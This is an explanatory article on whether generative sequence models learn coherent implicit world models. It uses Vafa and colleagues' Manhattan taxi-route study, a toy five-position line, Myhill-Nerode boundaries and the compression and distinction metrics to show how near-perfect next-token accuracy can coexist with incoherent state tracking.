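# Incoherent world models: why a generative model can predict its training data well and fail when conditions change

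## What is an implicit world model, and what makes one incoherent?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks then gave was valid on the real streets. But when the researchers forced the route off course, as a closed street would, the directions often began to include invalid turns.

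A driver who knows the city can handle a detour by using the same mental map to find another route. The networks were trained only on long lists of directions, so whatever they had in place of a map had to come from those lists. Researchers call this an implicit world model, meaning the version of a domain's states and rules that a system's behaviour or internals express, although nobody programmed it in. The Manhattan result is puzzling because the networks did well on the usual measure of success, predicting the next step correctly, and still failed.

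### Predicting the next token

A generative model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, and it produces new sequences by choosing from those probabilities again and again. The units of the sequence are tokens: word pieces in a chatbot, moves in a game record, compass directions in a taxi ride. For a history $s$ and a token $a$, write $m(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model $m$ gives to $a$ coming next. The chain rule of probability multiplies such one-step numbers together to give the probability of an entire sequence. For three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a row:

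$$P(abc) = m(a) \times m(b \mid a) \times m(c \mid ab),$$

where $m(a)$ is the probability that the sequence starts with $a$. Each further token adds one more factor.

The rule is exact, so a model with every next-token probability right would also have the probability of every longer sequence right. This is a decent reason to hope that next-token training leads to something like a map. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the rule to show how one training objective could teach a model both which actions to take and what those actions do. Zhu also warns that a model can produce plausible sequences and still predict badly when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way.

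During training, the model receives real sequences and incurs a penalty at each token. The standard penalty is $-\log m(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The average penalty is the training loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Engineers keep some sequences out of training, called held-out data, and measure the model's accuracy on them. High accuracy there shows that the model has not merely memorised its training sequences. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy on sequences of a different kind, because held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data.

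### A world of five positions

Picture an agent on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts at position 1, and at each step it moves left, stays or moves right. The line ends at both sides, so left is illegal at position 1 and right is illegal at position 5. The whole world fits in a table of where each move leads:

| Position | left | stay | right |
|---|---|---|---|
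| 1 | illegal | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | illegal |

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In this world, the state is the agent's position, since how the agent got there doesn't affect which moves are legal now. There are 14,411 legal histories of ten moves, and each ends in one of five states. The main purpose of a world model is to reduce many histories to a few states in this way. A state can also include more than a location. In the Manhattan data, it consists of the current intersection and the destination, because a ride may end only where the passenger wanted to go.

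Computer scientists call a world of this kind a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of tokens $\Sigma$, a starting state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives one fixed next state for each state and token, and a set $F$ of acceptable states. An illegal move leads to a reject state, and every later move stays there. On the line, $\delta$ is the table and $F$ is the five positions. Othello and street networks also fit this description, with far larger tables. Weather does not fit it naturally, and later debates are difficult partly because it is unclear how much carries over from worlds with an exact table to worlds without one.

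The line also shows why a good prediction score must be interpreted carefully. Suppose the agent chooses at random among its legal moves. At position 3, the best possible forecast gives each move a probability of one third, for a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. At position 1, there are two legal moves and the best loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Even a perfect model will predict the next move correctly only a third to half of the time. So researchers who work with such worlds often use a more lenient test, the next-token test, which measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal. The Manhattan networks scored close to 100% on it.

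Suppose instead that every agent in the training records is on an errand: it walks from 1 to 5, pausing now and then, and stays at 5 once it arrives. The training distribution is the range of such records and how often each occurs. A new errand with pauses in different places is in distribution. A history that contains "left" is out of distribution, even though the rules allow it. A perturbation is a deliberate change to events that leaves the rules the same, such as shoving an agent from position 4 back to 3.

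Suppose a model has learned to count steps right, allowing four and then only "stay". This rule is always correct on errands. After the shove, the agent has made three rights and one left, and its next step right takes it back to position 4 with the count at four. The rule now forbids a move that the world allows. The held-out errands could not have exposed this mistake. Most real cases are less clear-cut because distance from the training data is a matter of degree. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) treats a measure of that distance as a natural part of interpreting any accuracy score.

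### Three meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has no settled definition. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds that it is applied to planning modules, to video generators that don't represent actions, and to language models that may or may not represent cause and effect internally. People who disagree about whether a system has a world model often mean different things by the term.

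In its oldest technical use, a world model is an explicit simulator, a component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state or probabilities over next states. An agent uses it to compare plans before acting. For example, an agent at position 2 that wants to reach 5 can run "right, right, right" through the simulator and get 5, run "right, left, right" and get 3, and pick the first plan. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls an imagined sequence like this a rollout. Agents often carry out only the first move of the best plan, observe the result and plan again, so that errors in the simulator have less time to accumulate. The idea has a long history in control and reinforcement learning, and David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber helped to renew interest in it with *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network to model video-game-like environments,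 then used it to train a much smaller network that chose the actions. In such systems, it is clear where the world model is because the designers built it in explicitly.

A network trained only to continue sequences has no separate simulator, but its outputs still describe a world of some sort. Take any history and collect every continuation to which the model gives more than a negligible probability. Vafa and colleagues say that a model $m$ recovers the true world $W$ if, for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to $q$, those continuations are exactly the legal ones:

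$$L^m(s) = L^W(q).$$

Here $L^m(s)$ is the set of sequences the model can generate after $s$, and $L^W(q)$ is the set of sequences the world accepts from $q$. The definition concerns only outputs, so it would apply unchanged to a person or a printed book of answers.

Other researchers look inside the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the most careful definition of this sort. Start with a world $W$, and let $\alpha$ be the process that turns it into the network's input; on the line, $\alpha$ writes down the agent's moves. Cut the network at some layer, so that $f_1$ computes the internal activations from the input and $f_2$ computes the output from the activations. The network contains a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$,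 such that

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In other words, observing the agent's position in the world gives the same answer as feeding the move list to the network and reading the position from its activations. The function $g$ is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to extract a fact from activations. Simplicity matters because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could work out the position by itself, and we would then learn nothing about the network from its success.

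The definition still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. In the line example, position equals 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. This is a weighted sum of the input tokens, so a linear probe that recovers the position number has found only what was already in the move list. A linear probe that must instead answer five yes-or-no questions (at 1? at 2? and so on) avoids this problem, because no weighted sum of the moves equals 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else.

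The model counts as emergent if no equally simple function recovers it from the output either. It counts as causal if it affects what the network does, and testing this requires an intervention. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. A local world model holds for only part of the network's inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems can have at most local models.

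Evidence from a model's outputs can conflict with evidence from its internals. A table listing every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the resulting board would predict boards perfectly, but Li and colleagues observe that it seems unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Conversely, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a faithful street map inside one of the Manhattan networks whose directions had looked incoherent.

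World models differ in the questions they can help to answer, as well as in location. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a spectrum, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks them this way. A look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where Mercury will be tomorrow, but not what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator that includes gravity. Li and colleagues place their own definition at the level of the map, because it covers only whether a network represents the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A successful probe, such as those that found the board inside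 Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, is therefore evidence of a map, but may not show whether the network has a more powerful model.

### What coherence requires

A world model implicit in a generative model's outputs is coherent if all the outputs could describe the same set of states. The histories "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2, so the generative model must allow the same continuations after each. If it accepts "left, left" after one and rejects it after the other, no single position fits both outputs. The model must also keep different states apart. "Right" ends at position 2 and "right, right" at position 3, and "left, left" is legal only from 3, so a model that allows identical continuations after both histories has merged the two positions. Its updates must also follow fixed rules. No single transition table fits a model in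 which "stay" leaves the position unchanged early in a sequence but shifts it later.

A world model can be coherent without being true. A model that behaves exactly as though the line had six positions meets all of these requirements but still moves past the actual end at 5. Its error is consistent, so anyone who finds it can describe it in a sentence and predict when it will recur. An incoherent model's errors can't be summarized this way, and testing it on one history gives little assurance about how it will behave after a different history that ends in the same place.

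Explicit simulators need somewhat different conditions. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, distinguish a predictor, which is accurate one step ahead on data like its training data, from a simulator, whose steps remain usable when chained together. They require that long rollouts stay usable, that changing an action changes the predicted future in a stable and sensible direction, and that predicted futures obey the laws of the domain. On the line, an imagined agent must still be between 1 and 5 after a hundred moves, and replacing a "stay" with a "right" in open space must put it one position further along. One-step accuracy does not guarantee these properties. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 37% of hundred-step rollouts contain no errors.

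Inside a network, coherence applies to the reading that a probe extracts. The reading should depend on the agent's position, not on the path taken to reach it, and each new move should change the reading as the transition table specifies. Li and colleagues' equation covers only the dependence on position. Updating needs a separate test, and a further intervention is needed to show that the network uses the reading to produce its output.

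### Why people want more than prediction

People are interested in world models for uses that take a model beyond its training data. Predicting more taxi rides like those in that data doesn't require one.

Navigation is the clearest example. The traditional way to build a route-finder is to survey every street and run a search algorithm over the map. Vafa and colleagues describe the appeal of instead training a sequence model on directions from past trips, in the hope that it will learn the map and find routes without a survey. They point out that a similar hope motivates using language models on proteins, genes and chemical compounds. But a route-finder is especially useful when a street is closed, and records of ordinary trips include few closed streets.

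Simulation goes further, because people often use it to try things that have not happened. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an environment frame by frame as a user gives commands, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists counterfactual exploration and the training of other AI agents among its uses. A developer who trains a robot in a generated kitchen will have it do things that nobody filmed. If the model uses the wrong rules to generate the results of those actions, the robot will learn those rules.

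The most ambitious use is the discovery of scientific laws. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity. A law has to hold for systems that nobody has measured yet, so success on the measured ones is necessary but not sufficient. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a news report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a smaller trial by Vafa's co-author Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues. They gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's mechanics, hoping it would find the law of gravitation. It produced different laws for different systems, and all of them were wrong.

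## How can a model predict almost perfectly and still have its world wrong?

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a finite automaton describes a world, a model that predicts the next token exactly right after every legal history must also have a correct implicit world model. But trained networks' predictions are only approximately right, and such a network may have learned nearly the whole automaton or almost none of it.

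### Exact prediction is enough

"Exactly right" here means that the model gives a token positive probability when the token is legal and zero probability when it is not. For every state $q$, every history $s$ that leads to $q$ and every token $a$,

$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff \delta(q, a) \neq q_{\text{reject}}.$$

The relative probabilities of the legal tokens don't matter. According to a proposition by Vafa and colleagues, a model satisfies this condition if and only if it recovers the world.

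One half of the proof follows from the definition of recovery, which requires the model's possible continuations to match the legal ones at every length, including length one. For the other half, take a legal history and any continuation of it. The world accepts the continuation only if every token is legal when it comes up, because the reject state has no exit. The model can generate the continuation only if it gives every token positive probability at that point. By assumption, the first token meets both conditions or neither. If it is legal, adding it to the history gives another legal history, so the same is true of the second token, and so on. For instance, from position 1 on the line, "right, left, left" breaks the rules at its third move. An exact model gives that move zero probability, so it can't produce the sequence.

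The proposition requires a model to get the whole set of possible next tokens right after every legal history. The next-token test checks only the model's top prediction, on a sample of held-out histories. People also tend to treat a score near 100% as a pass, but the proposition doesn't cover models that make a few mistakes, and even the Manhattan networks made some on the test.

### A high score without a board

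Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show the danger of relying on nearly perfect prediction. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds $n$ discs. Play continues until the board is full, even if a player gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

Now take a model that gives each column a probability of one seventh after every history. It encodes no information about the board. Yet it can go wrong only when at least one column is full. If $n$ is 1,000, a column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it has room in 1,000 of those 1,001 cases. The share of boards on which all seven columns have room is therefore

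$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

The model treats all of the roughly $10^{21}$ different boards as the same, yet every move it might choose is legal on more than 99% of them. Making the columns taller gives a player more to keep track of, but it also raises the model's score.

The model's mistakes are all on boards with a full column. When only one column has room, six of the model's seven choices are illegal. Testing on a larger sample of boards would not expose this problem, because it would only make the 99.3% estimate more precise.

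### States that differ only later

The example works because very different boards allow the same next moves. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, shows where such boards must eventually differ. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem states that a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class. On the line, the legal histories fall into five classes, one for each position.

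Any two states of the smallest automaton therefore differ in their legal continuations. For example, positions 2 and 3 allow the same three next moves and first differ two moves ahead. So in principle, a model's outputs always contain enough information to show whether it has confused two states, but the continuation that distinguishes them may be long.

Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode interior of two states as the set of continuations that are legal from both. For positions 2 and 3, it includes "left" and "right, left, stay". The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at their last token. For position 3 against position 2, it includes "left, left" and "left, stay, left". For position 2 against position 3, it includes "right, right, right".

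The interior can be enormous. If the line has 1,000 positions, every sequence of 499 moves is legal from both of the middle positions, 500 and 501. The shortest sequences that are legal from only one of them consist of 500 moves in the same direction. In cumulative Connect-4, Vafa and colleagues show two boards with the same legal next moves that a sequence of four moves can separate, but about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate them. A model that treats such boards as the same will pass a test of single next moves, which is why Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction scores use longer continuations.

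The same problem arises when a model predicts probabilities instead of legality. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) groups histories into predictive states, each of which determines the probability of every possible continuation. Two states can give the same probabilities for the next token but differ over longer continuations. A system that remembers only the next-token probabilities will merge these states and predict worse at some later point.

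A theorem about agents draws a similar line between one step and many. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and chooses actions to achieve it. They show how to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The method is to offer the agent either of two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal how likely each transition is. Suppose the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals with up to $n$ successive parts. The reconstructed probability $\hat{P}$ then differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

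$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability one half, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075. At $n = 1$ the formula gives no useful bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method can do better for agents that are good only at goals they must achieve with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices contain no information about the transitions. The error bound also requires the agent to be competent from every starting state, which is a much stronger condition than a good average score on ordinary sequences.

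### What tracking the state is worth

The training loss is more sensitive than the next-token test, so it might reveal that a model ignores the state. The line shows how clearly the loss would reveal this.

Take again the agent that chooses at random among its legal moves. Over a long walk, the time it spends at a position is proportional to the number of moves that are legal there. With five positions, it spends 2/13 of its time at each end and 3/13 at each of the three positions between them. A predictor that tracks the position perfectly has a loss of $\ln 2$ at the ends and $\ln 3$ elsewhere, for an average of

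$$\frac{4}{13}\ln 2 + \frac{9}{13}\ln 3 \approx 0.974.$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Now take a predictor that ignores the history and gives the same probabilities at every step. Its best option is to match the overall frequencies of the moves: 5/13 for "stay" and 4/13 each for "left" and "right". Its average loss is

$$-\frac{5}{13}\ln\frac{5}{13} - \frac{8}{13}\ln\frac{4}{13} \approx 1.093.$$

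This predictor always ranks "stay" first, and "stay" is legal everywhere, so it scores 100% on the next-token test. The loss does register its ignorance, at 0.119 nats per step. But the gap shrinks as the line grows:

| Positions | Loss when tracking position | Loss when ignoring history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.974 | 1.093 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 1.0932 | 1.0986 | 0.0054 |
| 1,000 | 1.0981 | 1.0986 | 0.0005 |

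Almost all of the gap comes from the two ends of the line. At the ends, ignoring the position adds about 0.4 nats per step to the loss, however long the line is, and nearly a third of the moves the predictor generates are illegal. But an agent on the longest line is at an end only about once in 750 steps, so these errors barely raise the average loss. A network with a loss 0.0005 nats above the minimum might track the position perfectly and assign slightly wrong probabilities to the moves, or it might not track the position at all.

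Averaging can hide errors in real transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. They prove that if a transformer of a common kind copies every beginning of some endless string with certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly. As these strings get longer, the average penalty per symbol approaches zero. Their test case uses two strings, one all zeros and the other all zeros except for a final 1. If the strings are long enough, that one different symbol barely changes the output, and the transformer ends both copies with a zero. If it gave the correct final 1 a probability of 1%, the penalty for that symbol would be 4.6, but the average over a thousand symbols would be under 0.005. The training signal that would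 correct the error shrinks along with the average. They saw the predicted trend in a small transformer trained on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B language model.

A network can still track the state when it has only a weak incentive to do so. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on random walks across a two-dimensional grid, where each walk must reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles give three positions identical next-step probabilities, although the walks possible from them differ later. A network can therefore predict the next step without distinguishing these positions. The transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and their internal activations still contained coordinates that separate the three.

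The architecture explains this result. The first layer of these transformers averages all the moves so far, and the average move and the number of steps together determine the position, so the network can find the position with little further computation. The result is limited because position on an open grid is a sum of moves, and Li and colleagues exclude such easy facts from their definition of a learned world model. The grid experiments also did not test the network under a change of distribution, so they do not show whether the coordinates would support correct predictions on unusual walks.

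Cao and Vempala (2025) give a more general argument for optimism in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They prove that minimising the next-token loss also makes longer stretches of output realistic. Their argument uses a checker, which reads a real prefix and the next $k$ tokens and tries to tell whether those tokens are real or generated by the model. If it flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin $\alpha$, then making the flagged continuations less likely would lower the model's loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. So if a slightly larger network can't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no checker below a certain size can have a large margin. They prove this for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time.

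Their theorem explains why a model trained one token at a time can produce long passages of coherent text. But it allows a small margin, and it averages over prefixes from the training distribution. On the line of 1,000 positions, the predictor that ignores the history is well within those limits. For windows of ten moves, no checker could achieve even a 1% margin against it.

### Equal scores, different worlds

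A prefix from outside the training distribution raises a harder problem, because the loss doesn't depend on it at all. Write $P(s)$ for how often a history $s$ occurs in the training distribution and $\ell_m(s)$ for the model's expected penalty after it. The quantity that training tries to reduce is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\ell_m(s).$$

If $P(s)$ is zero, the model's predictions after $s$ have no effect on the sum. Two models that agree on every history in the training distribution will have the same loss, even with unlimited data, but may disagree on all other histories. The model that counted steps to the right and a model that tracked the position would score the same on errands and differ only after a shove.

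In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data and nothing in that data determines which one it returns. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers: $\beta$, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and $D$, how long they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

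Early cases grow by about 10% a day if $\beta$ is 0.2 per day and $D$ is 10 days, and also if $\beta$ is 0.6 per day and $D$ is 2 days. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and only about 1.5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the same equations they were fitting, so the form of the model was correct, but the forecasts still failed.

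They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic records, differing only in which of several closely correlated genetic variants each one used. The predictors were about equally accurate for British people outside the training data, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. The predictors' accuracy rankings in the two groups were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.135.

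Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to language models in *Position*. They trained a transformer on strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, and how the model completes it doesn't affect the test loss. The transformer nonetheless completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more transformers, one with a helpful extra training signal and one with a harmful one. All three reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the counts equal.

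The 43.7% result is evidence that models that fit the training data equally well are not equally likely to emerge from training. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the transformer's partial success to its inductive bias, meaning the patterns it favours when several fit the data. Underspecification therefore explains how a model can score well and still have a bad world model, but it doesn't predict how often this will happen.

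Giving every history some small probability solves the problem only for a model that reaches the minimum loss exactly, because only one set of predictions does so. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come as close to the minimum as one likes and still lack an important ability that the perfect model has. Their example is picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Prompts with many examples are so rare in their training distribution that getting them wrong hardly affects the loss.

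### Small errors over many steps

Even when conditions match the training data, small errors accumulate over a long sequence, as they do in a simulator's rollouts. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $t$ steps in a row are right with probability $p^t$. At 99.9% per step, a model completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. That number is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the run about ten times as long.

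The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that this kind of decay dooms models that generate text one token at a time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors in text are not all equally likely or equally harmful. In the studies they review, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and models often correct themselves. They built their alternative formula from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data. Their objection still seems right for prose, where a clumsy synonym does no lasting damage. It is weaker for a taxi route, because one impossible turn makes the whole route invalid.

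Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models became more likely to make a mistake on the current one. The correct update is the same whether or not the previous total was right, so the errors come partly from applying the rule inconsistently, not only from chance. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect. GPT-5, the best model Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

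Whether errors must accumulate depends partly on what the network can represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare two cases. If some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution, then with enough data the standard loss yields accurate whole sequences, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as the sequences get longer. If no setting does, training can choose a model whose error grows with the length of the sequence, even though a much better setting exists. The guarantee in the first case applies to sequences that start from the same distribution of contexts as the training data and then follow the model's own choices. It doesn't cover a detour around a closed street, where the model has to continue from a turn it didn't choose.

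## How can coherence be measured from a model's outputs?

Vafa and colleagues turn two of the requirements for coherence into scores. Compression measures how often a model treats histories that lead to the same state alike, and distinction measures how well it tells apart histories that lead to different states. Computing these scores requires the model's next-token probabilities and the true automaton, but no access to the model's internals.

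### The procedure

1. Pick two states of the true automaton, $q_1$ and $q_2$. For compression they are the same state, and for distinction they are different.
2. Pick a history $s_1$ that leads to $q_1$ and another history $s_2$ that leads to $q_2$.
3. Collect continuations, by generating them with the model or by searching the automaton.
4. Check whether the model accepts each continuation after $s_1$ and after $s_2$. It accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it more than some minimum probability.
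5. Compare the results with the true Myhill-Nerode boundary, the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last token.

The score is an average over many such pairs. For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues picked an intersection and a destination at random, then took two random walks backwards through the streets from that intersection, which gave them two routes of the same length ending there. Two move sequences that lead to the same board are harder to find in Othello, so they simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that at least two of the games reached.

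The comparison in the last step uses two fractions. The true boundary is $B^W$, and the model's boundary, $B^m$, contains the continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$ only at their last token. The set $D^W$ contains every continuation that is legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $D^m$ contains every continuation that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Vertical bars denote the size of a set, and $\cap$ denotes the intersection of two sets.

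Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap D^m|}{|B^W|}.$$

Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap D^W|}{|B^m|}.$$

Low recall means that the model misses real differences between states, and low precision means that it draws differences that do not exist. Continuations that are legal from both states and accepted by the model after both histories don't appear in either denominator. The huge number of easy cases that help a model score well on the next-token test therefore don't raise its recall or precision.

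### Two failures on the line

If we remove "stay" from the earlier line of five positions, positions 2 and 3 still allow the same next moves. The shortest continuation that separates them is still "left, left", which is legal only from 3. Let $q_1$ be position 3, with the history "right, right", and $q_2$ be position 2, with the history "right".

The true boundary is infinite, because there is no limit on how many moves an agent can make before it runs off the end. Only three of its sequences have five moves or fewer: "left, left", "left, right, left, left" and "right, left, left, left".

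Suppose a model merges the two positions and after either history accepts everything that is legal from 3. All of its next moves are legal after both histories, so it passes the next-token test. But it also accepts the three boundary continuations after both histories, when it should reject them after "right". Its distinction recall is therefore 0 out of 3. The model's own boundary is empty, so its precision is undefined.

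A second model handles those three continuations correctly, but after "right" it rejects "right, right, left", which is legal from both positions. If it makes no other mistakes within five moves, its recall is 1. Its own boundary then has four members, three of them correct, so its precision is 3/4.

The compression test compares two histories that lead to the same state. "Right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at position 3. Suppose a model accepts "left, left" after the shorter history but rejects it after the longer one, because it tracks the position incorrectly after the agent turns round. The same continuations are legal after both histories, so the true boundary is empty. Recall would be zero divided by zero, so compression has no recall score. The model's boundary contains "left, left", and anything in it is an error, so its precision is 0. Vafa and colleagues set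 precision to 1 when the model's boundary is also empty.

Each pair of histories therefore either passes or fails, and the compression score is in effect the share of pairs that pass. The result also depends on the order in which the two histories are compared. If "left, left" is this model's only mistake, the model accepts everything after the shorter history that it accepts after the longer one, so the pair passes when the order is reversed.

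A model can easily do well on just one of the two scores. The Connect-4 model that gives every column a probability of one seventh accepts any continuation of any history, so it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0. A model that treated every history as a separate state could have high distinction recall but poor compression, so the scores have to be read together.

### Sampling instead of listing

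Nobody can list a trained network's full boundary, because that would require running the network on every possible sequence. Each turn in a Manhattan route takes one of eight compass directions, so there are about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 30 turns.

Measuring compression takes much less than the full list, because a single disagreement makes a pair fail. Vafa and colleagues generate 30 complete continuations after the first history and check every token of each after the second. This can miss rare disagreements. If 1% of the model's continuations would expose a disagreement, 30 samples include one only about 26% of the time. At 10%, they include one about 96% of the time. On average, the measured score is therefore at least as high as the true score, and it tends to fall as the sample grows. For the network trained on shortest routes, it was 0.14 with 10 samples, 0.12 with 20 and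 0.10 with 30. These differences are within the margin of error, so a larger sample would probably have changed the score little.

The pass-or-fail rule also makes compression a strict test. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 tokens. If each token independently has a 99.9% chance of being accepted after the second history, the pair passes only about 22% of the time. A model with a compression score of 0.5 may therefore be making small, infrequent errors over long continuations rather than confusing half of its states.

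To measure distinction, Vafa and colleagues list the true boundary up to a length of five tokens and estimate the model's boundary from 30 samples. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves a long-known bound on the length needed: if any continuation separates two states of an automaton with $n$ states, then one with at most $n-2$ tokens does. The Manhattan automaton has a state for every pair of intersection and destination, about 21 million, so the bound is too large to be useful there. But much shorter continuations separate most pairs of intersections, and Vafa and colleagues found that limits longer than five gave similar results.

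The short limit affects what the score measures. Two states with the same intersection but different destinations differ only in where the ride may end, and most destinations are more than five turns away. Distinction recall in Manhattan therefore mainly tests whether a network distinguishes intersections. The score also averages over random pairs of states, most of which are far apart on the map, so a network that confused only neighbouring intersections would score only slightly lower.

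The length of the continuations matters more for compression. The network trained on random walks scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only one token after each history, but 50% when they checked complete continuations. This is direct evidence that tests of single next moves can miss most of the disagreements in a real network.

### Choosing the acceptance threshold

A transformer gives every token a probability above zero, so under a literal reading of the definition of recovery, it would accept every token. Vafa and colleagues instead count a token as accepted if its probability is above a threshold $\epsilon$, which they set at 0.01.

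Any threshold will misclassify some cases. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and agents on the line turn back once in 200 steps. A perfect predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.005, so the test counts a legal move as rejected. A threshold of 0.001 would fix this, but it would also accept an illegal move that a model makes once in 500 steps. The test also records a disagreement if a model gives the same token a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, though the predictions are almost identical.

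The appendix to Vafa and colleagues' paper repeats the Manhattan tests at other thresholds. For the network trained on random walks, the results were:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold falls, the network accepts more continuations after every history. Histories that lead to the same state then look more alike, and eventually so do histories that lead to different states. No row has all three numbers close to 1, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent whichever threshold they use.

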